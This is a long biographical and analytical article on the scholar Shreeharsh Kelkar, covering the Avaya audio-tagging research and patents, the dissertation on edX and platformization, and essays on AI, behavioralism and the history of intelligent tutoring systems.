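# Shreeharsh Kelkar: career, research and teaching on technology and society

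## From corporate software research to social science

Shreeharsh Kelkar is a social scientist who studies how software, data and artificial intelligence (AI) change work and expertise. Kelkar is a continuing lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, and writes a newsletter, *Technology and Society*, about AI, workplaces and the relationship between science and politics. Kelkar started out in engineering, researching office software at Avaya, a maker of business telephone systems, and then completed a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a dissertation on the software behind online college courses. In much of the later work, Kelkar examines what happens to a profession when software builders enter it and claim to supply only the tools.

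### Science and technology studies

Kelkar works in science and technology studies (STS), the social science and history of how people make, use and come to trust scientific knowledge and technologies. STS scholars tend to reject the idea that technology develops by its own logic and that society then adjusts. Kelkar raised this objection to Silicon Valley writing on inequality in a post for the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and computing. Such writing, Kelkar argued, treats technology as an autonomous force, when technological change actually results from negotiations between interest groups.

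A stock classroom example comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A speed bump slows drivers whether or not they respect the speed limit, so it does part of a police officer's job, and somebody decided that it should. In another CASTAC post, Kelkar worried that undergraduates would laugh off the speed bump as obvious, and looked for a case closer to their own experience. The example in the post's title is the Knee Defender, a gadget that lets an airline passenger stop the seat in front from reclining.

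In an author note on the same blog, Kelkar describes using historical and ethnographic methods. Ethnographers study people by observing them over long periods and interviewing them where they work or live. An ethnographer in a software company might sit in on meetings and compare what programmers do with what they say they do. The method is good for showing how people reach decisions but poor for showing how common a pattern is, because one researcher can watch only a few places. Kelkar's post on Alan Turing is a fair example of the historical work. In it, Kelkar criticizes the film *The Imitation Game* for a scene in which Turing builds a huge code-breaking machine alone with a screwdriver, and for crediting one person with what many people achieved.

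Students in MIT's doctoral program in History, Anthropology, and Science, Technology and Society (HASTS) use methods from history and anthropology to study how science and technology shape the world and are shaped by it, according to Dawn Walter in *What data scientists can learn from feminist social scientists in India*, an episode of the podcast Response-ability.Tech. Like Kelkar, Walter's guest, the HASTS student Radhika Radhakrishnan, came to the program from a technical background, having trained in computer science engineering as well as gender studies.

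Kelkar's dissertation, *Platformizing higher education* (2016), is about Massive Open Online Courses (MOOCs), which universities and companies offer to very large numbers of learners. Its main field site was edX, the online-course organization that MIT and Harvard founded in 2012.

### Making phone calls searchable

Kelkar's earliest listed publications date from 2007 and concern collaborative tagging. Golder and Huberman define this in *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems* as the process by which many users add keywords to shared content. The best-known sites at the time were Flickr, for photographs, and del.icio.us, for web bookmarks. Someone who saved a page on del.icio.us added whatever words seemed useful for finding it again, and other people could search by those words too.

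Golder and Huberman, who worked at HP Labs, found that the relative proportions of tags on a given web address were remarkably stable, even though no librarian had fixed the vocabulary. The tags came from thousands of individual choices, and together they gave a usable public description of the page.

Ajita John and Dorée Duncan Seligmann of Avaya presented a workshop paper in 2006 on how tagging could bear on expertise inside companies. Kelkar was first author, with both of them, of *An Activity-based Perspective of Collaborative Tagging*, presented in 2007 at the International Conference on Weblogs and Social Media in Boulder, Colorado. Two more papers that year applied tagging to telephone conversations. Kelkar, John, Seligmann and two other co-authors wrote *Collaborative Tagging and Persistent Audio Conversations* for a September workshop in Limerick, Ireland. Kelkar also co-wrote *Designing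 for persistent audio conversations in the enterprise* for a November design conference in Chicago.

People can search emails and documents stored on a server, but a phone call leaves no record of what the callers worked out. In the Chicago paper's title, "persistent" means that a conversation leaves a lasting record. The researcher Thomas Erickson had given the word this sense in a 1999 article that the paper cites. The Avaya design let people on a call choose, through the telephone, to archive and share it. They and their colleagues could then use a website to annotate, search and play back the archived calls. The website also drew the links between people, tags and conversations, so that someone who found one relevant call could see who had taken part and what else they had talked about.

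The team tested the website in a pilot study and concluded that its picture of the social network was effective. The evidence is thin because the study used simulated data. It could show that people understood the display, but only real use could show whether employees would agree to record their calls and then bother to tag them. The digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery lists only two later papers that cite the Chicago paper, one of them by the same team.

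Avaya set out the commercial purpose in a press release for the Third International Conference on Collaborative Computing, in White Plains, New York. The release, dated November 15 without a year, names John and Kelkar as research scientists at Avaya Labs and Seligmann as director of collaborative applications research. It mainly promotes the technology as a way to find people. A field technician could search past calls for a colleague who knew how to fix a customer's problem, and a marketing director could look for staff who already understood a new market. Human resources executives could map where expertise lay in the company and plan hiring and training around it.

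That last use is more sensitive than the others because it turns employees' conversations into information about the employees. There is no mention of consent in the release, but in the design paper, participants at least opt in to archiving a call.

### Tagging a call while it happens

The 2007 system worked on finished conversations, but by 2010 the team had moved tagging into the live call. *Some observations on the "live" collaborative tagging of audio conferences* (Kelkar, John and Seligmann, 2010) discusses the practice inside a company. It is a four-page paper from CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. A patent with the same three inventors, *Method and System for Live Collaborative Tagging of Audio Conferences*, describes the mechanism at length. The provisional application was filed on March 17, 2010, a few weeks before the conference, and the full application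 on June 18. Avaya owns the patent, which was granted on March 5, 2013.

The patent defines a tag as a remark that someone attaches to all or part of a recording. An "instant tag" marks a single moment, such as the start of a new topic. A "deep tag" covers a stretch of the call whose length the user chooses. A "whole tag", such as the names of the speakers, applies to the entire recording.

Suppose that three people join a conference call and a recorder starts. Each has a screen with a box for typing a remark and a button for each kind of tag. One listener hears the speaker bring up an acquisition, types "acquisition" and clicks "start deep tag." By then the topic is already some seconds old, so the listener can choose an offset from a menu, and the system moves the start of the tag back by that much:

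start of tagged stretch = time of click − offset

In the patent's example, a click at 11:05:22 with a ten-second offset sets the start at 11:05:12. While the discussion continues, the deep tag stays open, and the listener can add instant tags or start a second deep tag that overlaps the first. Anyone else on the call can do the same independently. When the speaker leaves the subject, the listener clicks "apply deep tag," and the system attaches the word "acquisition" to everything between the start time and that click. If the listener decides that the remark was useless, they click "abort deep tag" instead, and the system discards the tag.

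The finished tag appears on the other participants' screens in a list of recent tags, with each contributor's name in parentheses. The patent's sample entry is "Growth vs cost and cash," from Ajita. In some versions, tags that people enter more often appear larger. The speaker can watch the list while talking and, if a tag reads like a question about something said ten minutes earlier, go back and answer it, so someone who would never have interrupted can still change the course of the meeting.

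After the call, a colleague who missed it can open the recording, select "acquisition" and hear only that part. Selecting an instant tag plays the recording from the marked moment onward, and selecting a whole tag plays all of it. The colleague can also list every tag that one person contributed, which serves the earlier aim of finding out who knows what.

The inventors had to show how this differed from existing tools. Students could already attach digital notes to a recorded lecture, but only for their own later use. Audiences could comment during a talk by instant message or Twitter, but in a separate channel. The patent's broadest claim is therefore based on the live, shared display. During the call, the system makes a tag from one user's remark and shows it to at least two users, then shows them a second tag, regardless of who is speaking or listening. Only narrower claims cover the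 ability to choose where a tagged stretch begins and ends.

The inventors wrote that live tags had "the potential of changing the content" of a meeting, and that they wanted to add something to the proceedings without disrupting them. These aims are in tension, because a speaker who reads and answers tags, or a listener who types them, is attending to two conversations. A patent need not show that anyone benefits from the invention, and this one does not measure whether the gain outweighs the distraction.

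A second patent, *System and method for displaying a tag history of a media event* (John, Kelkar and Seligmann, 2015), describes a system for people who join a call or other event late. A tag cloud, which shows more popular words in larger type, sums up the whole event, so a latecomer cannot tell from it which subjects came first or which have just taken over. The system divides the event into intervals and calculates how important each tag was in each one, based on how often people entered it and other information, such as who was speaking. It then shows the results in order, as an animation in which the words grow and shrink. The latecomer can watch the animation and jump to the part of the recording that matters. The three inventors filed the application on July 30, 2010, and the patent office granted the patent on April 28, 2015, a year before Kelkar's dissertation.

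### The move to MIT

The change of subject probably came soon after those filings. In the csauthors.net bibliography *Shreeharsh Kelkar*, the entry after the 2010 conference paper is a 2013 workshop paper about two models of learning, and everything later belongs to the social science or history of computing. According to MIT's record of the dissertation, Kelkar completed a PhD in the HASTS program in 2016, with the anthropologist Graham Jones as advisor. Kelkar's earlier degrees, year of entry to MIT and dates of employment at Avaya are unconfirmed. The patents do not establish the Avaya dates, since an inventor can leave before a company files.

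Kelkar's author notes for the newsletter and the CASTAC blog describe research on technology and institutions but do not mention Avaya or give a reason for changing fields.

Kelkar's corporate software research overlapped with social science. *Designing for persistent audio conversations in the enterprise* has eleven references, including a 1986 paper by Julian Orr, an anthropologist who studied how photocopier technicians diagnosed faults by telling each other stories. It also cites a 1999 paper on organizational memory that uses "boundary objects," a term from the sociology of science for things that different groups share but understand in their own ways. Designers of workplace software commonly read such studies, and several people compiled the reference list, so it is weak evidence of Kelkar's own motives.

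Expertise is the clearest common subject. The Avaya team wanted software to help a company locate its experts. In a later CASTAC post, *Crowdsourcing the Expert*, Kelkar wrote about computer scientists who were trying to replace experts with a combination of programs and untrained workers. Those researchers rarely specified their own expertise, so Kelkar asked what they were experts on.

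## Doctoral fieldwork at edX and the argument about platforms

From 2013 to 2015, Kelkar followed the staff of edX as they tried to reinvent education with MOOCs. They had set out to design courses with university professors but switched to supplying them with software. Kelkar's dissertation and a later article explain how that happened and who lost authority as a result.

MOOCs caused a sensation in 2012, when three start-ups, Udacity, Coursera and edX, began working with universities to teach anyone with an internet connection. In *Reengineering Elite Universities*, Gebre-Medhin (2018) traces the movement to Stanford's computer science department. Sebastian Thrun, who taught there, wanted to know whether there was a huge unmet demand for training in machine learning, and whether people outside Stanford could do as well as its undergraduates.

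Kelkar studied the programmers who wrote edX's software, the instructors at partner universities who made courses with it, and the researchers who used the courses to study education. Kelkar talked to edX employees about their jobs, compared the organization's earlier and later job advertisements, and examined the screens on which instructors built courses. Job advertisements are useful evidence because they record what an employer wanted at the time and don't depend on people's later memories.

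Kelkar's university, MIT, had co-founded edX, which probably made access easier. This connection also put Kelkar close to one side of a dispute, because course teams at MIT came to want more say over the software.

### Two models of learning

Kelkar was at MIT by the summer of 2013, when Pardos and Schneider (2013) launched a workshop on MOOCs at a joint meeting of two conferences, on AI in education and educational data mining. Kelkar's one-page abstract for the workshop, *Two Models of Learning*, contrasts two groups of scholars. Computational learning scientists think of learning as taking in particular pieces of knowledge, so for them teaching means arranging the pieces to suit the learner's capacities. Cultural anthropologists think of learning as becoming a member of a community. In their view, school trains students in one style of learning, and a student's social and cultural resources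 affect how well they pick it up.

Researchers using the two models look at different evidence. If many students in an online physics course got stuck on momentum, a computational researcher would compare their routes through the videos and exercises to find one that works. An anthropologist would read the discussion forum to see how students talk to each other and to the teacher, and how they make sense of the idea together.

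Kelkar thought the anthropological model might suit humanities courses better, because their assignments tend to be essays or discussions, though he did not call either model wrong. The abstract ends with a suggestion for engineers that draws on an old dispute within AI. One side held that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols by rules (the physical symbol system hypothesis), and the other that people act mainly by responding to the situation they are in (situated action). Kelkar suggested that programs from the second side might help someone build a computer model of learning as socialization, but he had no system or data to support this. Whether anything like it reached students would depend on the people who built the software, and they became central to his dissertation.

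### The dissertation's concepts

In *Platformizing higher education*, Kelkar classifies the software behind MOOCs as "software-as-platform." Its makers tend to call it a tool or a platform because they let users decide its ultimate purpose. A payroll program, by contrast, has a fixed purpose before anyone installs it.

Although the software's purpose may be open, it still comes with norms. Kelkar lists six, of which open-endedness is the most important. Makers also work in fast, repeated cycles, base decisions on data, personalize what each user gets, and value scalability, the capacity to serve many more users without a matching rise in effort. The sixth norm, "governance for emergent effects," is harder to define. Roughly, managers watch what a large number of users do and adjust the system to encourage the results they want, rather than telling users what to make. Most of these norms are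 common in commercial web software generally, so the concept depends heavily on open-endedness to identify a distinct type.

Kelkar argues that Silicon Valley's norms and practices enter other institutions through such software, and calls this process "platformization." For example, a university that puts a course on a MOOC platform can collect data on every click a student makes, which gives it a new way to judge teaching even if its professors didn't ask for one.

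The dissertation also describes a new form of expertise, "tool-making." Tool-makers see themselves as building software whose users determine its purpose, but they decide which other experts' knowledge goes into it. For example, a programmer who builds a quiz tool has to decide whether students get a hint after a wrong answer. That choice relies on some theory of learning, which the programmer picks, and the instructor who later writes the questions may never notice it.

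Four chapters between an introduction and a conclusion develop these ideas. In chapter 2, Kelkar analyzes the public debate about MOOCs. Chapter 3 covers the institutions, software and people that together produce the courses and new knowledge about education. Chapter 4 traces how edX changed from an educational organization into a software organization. In chapter 5, Kelkar describes computer scientists as a rising class of tool-makers who move into new fields by drawing on other people's expertise while presenting themselves as neutral builders of systems.

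### How edX became a platform

Kelkar developed the history of edX into *Engineering a platform* (2018), an article in *New Media & Society* first published online in September 2017. It begins with companies such as Facebook and YouTube, which often avoid regulation by claiming to be mere infrastructure with little control over their users. Other scholars had shown that these companies gain power over users by designing the interfaces and algorithms. Kelkar argues that the power comes from shaping people's jobs, particularly by deciding which work counts as "software" and which as "education."

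Kelkar retold the story for a general audience in *We do software so that you can do education*, a post on the blog Culture Digitally. At first, edX had two main divisions, the engineers, who wrote the software, and the "Fellows," who worked between the engineers and the instructors at partner universities. Early advertisements for Fellows asked for a PhD in an academic discipline and an interest in "innovative pedagogies." A Fellow with a physics doctorate was supposed to understand physics, the software and how to teach, and Fellows saw this combination as central to their professional identity.

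The arrangement was hard to expand because each new course needed a Fellow's time. edX was a nonprofit but needed a steady income, and its leaders considered two ways of getting one. They could make a few highly innovative courses with selected partners and license them for a fee, or they could offer a very large number of courses, hoping that some learners would pay a small fee for a "verified certificate." They chose the second, so instructors had to be able to build courses without a Fellow's help.

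Engineers therefore built Studio, a program for making courses. It works much like WordPress and other blogging software. Instructors add the content without writing code, and the program controls how it looks. If instructors needed help, edX expected their universities to provide it.

edX also recast the Fellows' job as a management role, with titles such as "program manager" and "relationship manager." The new managers gave technical support and advice on best practices through documentation, seminars and phone meetings, but did not advise on teaching. The job advertisements stopped mentioning an interest in pedagogy. Many of the original Fellows left, some for partner universities where they could keep working on teaching. Newer managers often came from business consulting.

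Instructors went from collaborators to users. Kelkar compares them to people who upload videos to YouTube and to developers who write iPhone apps, since edX hoped they would supply content and build new things on top of its software. One employee summed up this division of labor in the phrase that became the post's title. In Kelkar's account, the word "tool" helped make the arrangement attractive. He cites the historian Fred Turner, who showed how computer pioneers used the same word to turn the computer from a symbol of bureaucracy into a means of personal liberation.

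edX grew from 3 partners and 7 courses in 2012 to more than 90 partners and 600 courses by the time Kelkar wrote the post. That is also a rise from about two courses per partner to nearly seven, so existing methods of production would have come under strain even if the number of partners had stayed the same.

Instructors now had the same formal status everywhere, but they did not all get the same help. At well-funded universities such as Harvard and MIT, they had support teams and began to see themselves as innovators who stretched the limits of the software. edX had once hired Fellows with a mix of skills, and some of that mix moved to campuses that could afford it.

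### The learning engineer

A Fellow whom Kelkar calls Robin described the job as "learning engineer," someone on the boundary between teaching and software, and between academia and corporate life. MIT course teams later used the same term for themselves. An official MIT report then defined learning engineers as experts who know the latest educational technologies and can use new online tools well. This appears to be *Online Education: A Catalyst for Higher Education Reforms* (2016). Harvard Magazine's *MOOCs in the Classroom, and for Degrees* (2016) names the MIT engineers Karen Willcox and Sanjay Sarma as the report's lead authors.

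Joshua Kim, who worked on teaching and learning at Dartmouth College, replied that he had never heard the title. Dartmouth called such people instructional designers. Kelkar takes Kim's puzzlement as a sign that more than the label was changing. In Kelkar's view, the MOOC pioneers were trying to turn teachers and education researchers into something like Silicon Valley software workers, who run A/B tests (experiments that show different versions to different users) and produce findings that others can act on. Critics had assumed that the pioneers wanted to replace teachers with AI.

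This describes what Kelkar saw better than the prediction of replacement does, since edX relied on more and more instructors as it grew. But a job title is weak evidence that the work changed. Instructional designers also use software and test what they make, so measuring the change would require comparing their daily work with that of learning engineers.

### How far the argument reaches

Kelkar states the main conclusion more strongly in the abstract of *Engineering a platform* than in the Culture Digitally post. In the abstract, the power of platforms in general "stems from" their ability to shape roles and the division of labor. In the post, edX "illustrates one mechanism" by which platform companies gain influence. The fieldwork supports the weaker claim much better, because a study of one organization can show that a mechanism exists and how it works, but not how common it is or whether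 it matters more than control of an algorithm.

edX is also an unusual platform. Its most important users were universities, which had their own staff, money and reputations, and two of them had founded it. A person who posts videos on YouTube has nothing like that bargaining power. This could count in Kelkar's favor, because if even Harvard and MIT lost influence over the software, weaker users elsewhere can hardly expect more. On the other hand, edX had to recruit institutions one at a time and keep them happy, so its managers may have mattered more than they would at a company with millions of anonymous users. Shestakofsky and Kelkar (2020), in *Making platforms work*, take up this kind of work. They argue that research on platforms has neglected the employees who deal with users personally and try to win their consent.

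A skeptic could also attribute the changes at edX to growth alone. Organizations tend to standardize and specialize as they expand, and a team that works closely with three universities cannot do the same with ninety. Kelkar replies that growth was itself a choice, since edX's leaders could have made a few courses and licensed them. This shows that the platform was not inevitable, though it does not show that the alternative would have covered its costs.

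Kelkar also suggests that edX reversed the usual order in educational technology, where technologists are supposed to implement what teaching experts ask for. At edX, the software came first and shaped the teaching. Kelkar probably overstates the contrast, because universities had been buying ready-made course software such as Blackboard since the late 1990s, and instructors had to fit their teaching to that too.

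The dispute between edX and its founders tests the claim that software and education are separate. Course teams at Harvard and MIT argued that the software had a theory of teaching built into it, and that they, as the experts on teaching, should have more influence over it. The architects at edX accepted the first point but still wanted the final say on which features to build, because they understood the software best and could see what would help all the partners.

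The second reason is a good one. Harvard and MIT had support staff and ambitious instructors, and a feature they wanted might have been useless to a college with neither, so somebody had to choose between the partners' requests. But an engineer who knows the software can estimate how much work a feature will take to build, and that knowledge is little help in judging whether students will learn from it. The architects had also conceded that the software contains a theory of teaching, so they could no longer say that they only did software. They had an interest of their own as well, because edX's income depended on adding courses. They could have kept control of the engineering and let a committee with members from all the partners vote on priorities.

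Gebre-Medhin's dissertation offers an independent check, because it covers the same events from the universities' side. Gebre-Medhin interviewed 45 leaders at Stanford, MIT and Harvard, and tracked how people wrote about online education using a statistical method that finds recurring themes in large collections of text. Stanford administrators responded to their entrepreneurial professors by creating a for-profit company, while MIT and Harvard rejected profit as a central aim. Gebre-Medhin concludes that the universities were competing for leadership in computer science more than for revenue.

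This is compatible with Kelkar's emphasis on revenue, because Gebre-Medhin asks why universities entered the field and Kelkar asks why edX changed once it was running. A university can found a nonprofit for prestige, and the nonprofit's staff will still need to cover their costs. Gebre-Medhin and Kelkar also agree that computer scientists gained influence over how universities teach.

Gebre-Medhin's account is harder to reconcile with platformization. Thrun and the founders of Coursera were Stanford professors, and they built their first courses through quick experiments, as was normal in computer science. If so, some of the norms that Kelkar attributes to Silicon Valley already existed in universities, and MOOCs spread them from computer science to other departments. That is still a shift in power, but it seems to come less from outside the university.

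### edX after the fieldwork

The platform model did not keep edX independent. In June 2021, MIT and Harvard announced its sale for $800 million to 2U, a publicly traded company that helped universities run online programs. *2U Buys edX for $800M, In Surprise End to Nonprofit MOOC Provider* (Young, 2021) reported that edX had 35 million users and more than 3,000 courses, but had fallen behind Coursera in fundraising and reach. According to MIT News, the pandemic had changed the market so quickly that a nonprofit found it hard to keep pace.

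Under the terms in MIT's *A new future for edX*, the proceeds went to a nonprofit, and edX became a subsidiary of 2U with a commitment to the public good in its charter. The agreement also preserved Open edX, the open-source version of the software, which other organizations can run and modify. A university with enough programmers could therefore get around edX's decisions about features. The sale also limits Kelkar's account of the founders' decline. Harvard and MIT had lost much of their influence over the software, but edX's board sold the organization with the support of both universities' leaders.

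2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024 after struggling with heavy debts since the purchase, as Times Higher Education's *Online course provider 2U files for bankruptcy* (2024) reported. It emerged that September as a private company. Lenders exchanged about $527 million in debt for ownership, according to Higher Ed Dive (2024). In an April 2026 press release, 2U said edX had more than 5,300 programs and 250 partners. The partners include companies as well as universities, so the figures are not directly comparable with Kelkar's. In August 2026, the analyst Phil Hill wrote about layoffs at 2U and called mere survival a poor strategy for a company that had been through bankruptcy.

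Kelkar returned to the subject on June 23, 2025, in *Will EdTech change the university?*, an hour-long interview with Mark Fabian on the podcast ePODstemology. The two discussed whether MOOCs would displace the traditional university or had only been a fad, how they compare with educational YouTube videos, and whether the people who start such ventures deserve trust.

New educational technologies may last without displacing existing institutions. Reich, who studies online learning at MIT, argues in *Learning Analytics and Learning at Scale* that schools and universities "domesticate" new technologies by fitting them into existing routines. Reich gives the example of Quizlet, a website that tens of millions of American students use for digital flashcards. It spread easily because students already used flashcards, and for the same reason it changed little. Thrun had predicted that in 50 years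 only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education. Reich replies that new technologies rarely, if ever, displace existing educational systems.

Domestication is a serious challenge to platformization, because in Reich's account the institution changes the technology more than the technology changes the institution. Kelkar's findings about jobs inside edX could still be correct if the effects stopped at its partners' online-course teams, but platformization requires the new norms to reach people who have nothing to do with MOOCs. The evidence for this is mixed. Reich finds that researchers have learned little from the huge records of learners' clicks about how people learn, which counts against the early hopes for data-driven teaching. But Reich's remedy is for researchers to vary course designs systematically and test the results, which is close to the work that Kelkar expected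 of them. The job title has lasted too. MIT Open Learning, the university's online-education office, lists a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Military Learning* called "Learning Engineering at a Glance."

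## Publications on AI, interfaces and expertise

At edX, Kelkar had seen software change teachers' work without replacing the teachers. He made a similar but broader argument in *How (Not) to Talk about AI*, an April 2017 post for CASTAC. The post describes a conversation that STS scholars often have with engineers. The engineer says that AI is coming whether people want it or not, and that programs will do many tasks that have always needed humans. The scholar replies that this account is incomplete, because companies are also rearranging the world around the technology by putting software everywhere and connecting it to flexible human labor that a program can call on immediately.

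Suppose a phone app turns photographs of receipts into expense reports. The program reads the clear receipts and sends the blurred ones to people at home, who earn a few cents for each. The customer gets a finished report within minutes and credits the program with all of it, though the report also depended on a system for finding workers at short notice.

In Kelkar's post, the engineer thinks the scholar means that programs are not really intelligent, and asks how to explain the amazing robot videos. The scholar admits that the innovation is real but says the matter is complicated. Kelkar suggests that it is sometimes best to drop the subject at that point.

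Kelkar's scholar calls the change "as much" a triumph of rearrangement as of innovation, but a typical conversation can't show how much each contributed. The balance also changes as programs improve. A better receipt reader would send fewer photographs to the workers and so deserve more of the credit. Kelkar was writing more than five years before ChatGPT, so the comparison is best read as a judgment about the AI of 2017. Bonnie Nardi and Hamid Ekbia also wrote about hidden labor for CASTAC, in a post on "heteromation," their word for computer systems that rely on people to do essential work for little or no pay.

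### Behaviorists and behavioralists

In December 2020, Kelkar wrote about what critics of technology get wrong about engineers. The documentary *The Social Dilemma* had just presented social media as a machine for capturing attention. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, had made a more developed case in her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, arguing that companies such as Google and Facebook collect detailed records of what people do, learn to predict their behavior, and steer it for profit. In her account, these companies rule by modifying behavior rather than by violence, as totalitarian governments did. She traced the method to behaviorism, the school of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, and warned that it would destroy human freedom.

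In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) objects when companies present their own decisions as the inevitable result of the machines they use. Her example is Google's practice of keeping search histories indefinitely, which the public learned about in 2009. Kelkar had already made the same criticism of Silicon Valley writing on inequality.

In *Are Surveillance Capitalists Behaviorists?* (Culture Digitally, 2020), Kelkar argues that they are not. Behaviorists explained actions as responses to outside stimuli and left the mind out of their science. From the 1950s, cognitive scientists pushed them aside by treating the mind as something that processes information, and AI began as part of that revolt. Some of its ideas came from engineers working on radar and anti-aircraft guns, who had learned to think of a gun and its operator as one system that adjusts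 to feedback. Cold War politics also helped the cognitive scientists, because Americans did not want to hear that the environment shapes the citizens of a free country.

Kelkar calls the engineers "behavioralists" instead. They accept steering individuals if it makes the larger system behave in a way they consider useful, and they don't see this as reducing anyone's freedom. They draw mainly on behavioral economics, which holds that people often choose badly and that a well-designed "choice architecture" can help them. A default setting is a simple example, because most people leave it unchanged.

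A video service might run an A/B test to decide whether the next video should start automatically. Half of its users must click to continue, and the other half get autoplay, which they can turn off. The first group watches for 40 minutes a day and the second for 50. A behaviorist would say that the service changed the stimulus and got ten more minutes of the response. A behavioralist would say that every screen has some default, that this one saves viewers a click, and that anyone who dislikes it can turn it off. Both describe the same result, so the extra ten minutes can't show whether the viewers became less free.

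This matters for regulation because a company accused of controlling its users can point to the switch. Kelkar worried that critics who make this accusation repeat the companies' own advertising. When critics accused the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica of manipulating Americans into voting for Donald Trump, they credited it with the power it had been trying to sell to campaigns, and they drew attention away from Facebook's carelessness with outside developers. Kelkar also thought that companies had a persuasive reply. The anthropologist Chris Kelty describes Silicon Valley's ideal as a kind of "positive liberty," in which technology shapes people to make them freer. Mark Zuckerberg's 2017 manifesto, which uses the word "community" more than 100 times, presents Facebook as this kind of tool.

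Kelkar feared that the public would side with Zuckerberg, and cited California's Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that let companies such as Uber keep treating their drivers as contractors. The vote is poor evidence for that fear, because it concerned employment and the companies vastly outspent their opponents.

The essay's evidence about engineers is better but still limited. Nick Seaver found that designers of music recommendation systems want to "hook" listeners but also see themselves as guides and educators. Canay Özden-Schilling found a similar attitude among designers of electricity grids, and Kelkar had found it among the engineers who built MOOCs. The slot machine designers in Natasha Schüll's study of Las Vegas, by contrast, had no such ideals and wanted only to keep gamblers playing. Kelkar reports all this fairly, but none of it comes from the teams that run advertising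 or news feeds at Google or Facebook, the companies Zuboff's charge is mostly about.

In *Hooked*, a guide to building habit-forming products, Nir Eyal takes the idea of "variable rewards" from Skinner, which Kelkar also has to explain away. He replies that "reward" here mostly means feedback. That is a stretch, since unpredictable rewards are a standard behaviorist technique for keeping an animal at a task.

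Zuboff could be right about the effects of engineers' products even if Kelkar is right about what the engineers think. A designer who sincerely wants to help viewers may still work for a company that keeps whichever version makes more money. But the distinction gives regulators a useful test that the designers have already accepted. Eyal quotes the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who say nudges should help people make better choices "as judged by themselves." The video service could ask its viewers the next day whether they were glad of the extra ten minutes. If most said no, autoplay would fail by the designers' own standard. Kelkar does not take the argument this far, and leaves the question of how to answer the companies for another time.

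When Kelkar shared his *Essay on Silicon Valley and behaviorism* (2021) with a mailing list for historians of computing, he said he was agnostic about whether the label "behaviorist" was tactically useful. Fenwick McKelvey replied that "behavioralism" already had a history in the social sciences. It drew partly on the work of Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited information make decisions, but also on that of the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. Around 1968, Pool and the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider won funding for Project Cambridge as a behavioralist project. McKelvey also asked whether Simon's work should be separated from behavioral economics, even where the two reach similar conclusions. Kelkar's essay groups them together, and it would be stronger if it showed which of them the engineers had learned from.

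A special issue of *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* in the same year was about interface design. The bibliography *Shreeharsh Kelkar* lists Kelkar as an author of the issue's introduction, subtitled "The Evolution of Human-Computer Interaction."

### How a program tutors a student

Kelkar's next article in the *Annals*, *Between AI and Learning Science* (2022), is about intelligent tutoring systems, a much older kind of educational software than MOOCs. It examines how their makers kept the field alive while support for AI boomed and collapsed, and how they got their programs into schools. Kelkar had outlined the history at a January 2018 conference. *The Unreasonable Success of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kelkar, 2018) dates the first such programs to the 1960s and places the center of the later field at Carnegie Mellon University.

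The original aim was to simulate a human tutor. As the student works on a task, such as a geometry proof, the program estimates what the student knows and chooses hints and problems to match. In *Cognitive Tutors* (1995), Anderson, Corbett and colleagues review ten years of this work at Carnegie Mellon. They started from ACT, John Anderson's theory of human thought, and modeled how students solved problems in algebra, geometry and the programming language LISP. Each model is a set of if-then rules. An algebra rule might be "if an equation has the form ax = b, divide both sides by a."

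Suppose a student sees 3x = 12 and writes x = 9. The program checks the answer against its correct rules and finds no match. It then tries rules for common mistakes, and one of them, subtracting 3 instead of dividing by it, gives 9. The program can then give a hint about what "3x" means instead of only marking the answer wrong.

The program also has to decide when the student has had enough practice. The Carnegie Mellon tutors did this with a method called knowledge tracing, which keeps a running estimate of the probability, p, that the student has learned a given rule. A student who knows the rule may still slip, with probability s, and one who doesn't may guess correctly, with probability g. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes:

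p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

If p is 0.4, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. A wrong answer lowers it to about 0.08. The program then allows for the chance, t, that the student learned the rule from the exercise itself:

new p = p′ + (1 − p′)t

With t at 0.1, the estimate ends at about 0.78 after a correct answer and 0.17 after a wrong one. The student keeps getting problems that need the rule until the estimate passes a threshold, commonly 0.95. With these numbers, that takes three correct answers in a row.

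The tutoring programs were built from handwritten rules, an approach researchers call "good old-fashioned AI." It had a poor reputation by the time Kelkar was writing, and he considers the programs an unusual success for it. They also had links to machine learning, because every student who used one left a record that researchers could analyze.

### From AI researchers to learning scientists

Kelkar argues that the field survived because its members took on a second professional identity as "learning scientists" while keeping their credentials in AI. They claimed to be experts on how people learn, and regarded this expertise as separate from, and more important than, knowledge of the subject or the technology. With both identities, they could seek money for education research when funders lost interest in AI.

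In 2005, the National Science Foundation awarded $50 million over ten years to Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Learning, a company spun off from research at Carnegie Mellon. The grant created the Pittsburgh Science of Learning Center. According to Kelkar, the center became the main support for at least three research communities (AI in education, the learning sciences and educational data mining) and supplied them with data and people as well as money.

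By writing of "crafting" these identities, Kelkar makes the change seem more calculated than it may have been. Anderson had published the ACT theory by 1983, and the tutors were partly a way of applying it. Doroudi (2023), who also writes about the history of AI and education, quotes a 1977 statement by Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert that AI's goal was to understand intelligent processes in whatever physical form they occur. For researchers who saw AI this way, studying how children learn was already part of their work. Kelkar could answer that a sincere interest in learning doesn't by itself bring authority or grants, and that researchers still had to persuade funders to treat learning science as a separate field.

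### What changed when the tutors went to school

Carnegie Learning started in 1998, and by Kelkar's 2018 account more than 1,000 American schools used its main product, Cognitive Tutor. To get the programs into Pittsburgh schools, their makers had to give teachers substantial authority. This changed their idea of the product from a stand-alone program that imitated a human tutor to a learning aid for a teacher and students working together. A teacher might explain a topic to the whole class, then help students who are stuck while the class practices on the computers.

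The makers' statements support Kelkar on this. Kenneth Koedinger, who helped develop Cognitive Tutor, told Education Week (2017) that it doesn't matter whether a tutoring system is like a human if it works better in some ways. He was no longer defending the original aim of imitating a human. Education Week also found that developers agreed teachers were critical to making the systems work. The developers had a commercial reason to say so, since teachers are unlikely to welcome a program they expect to replace them.

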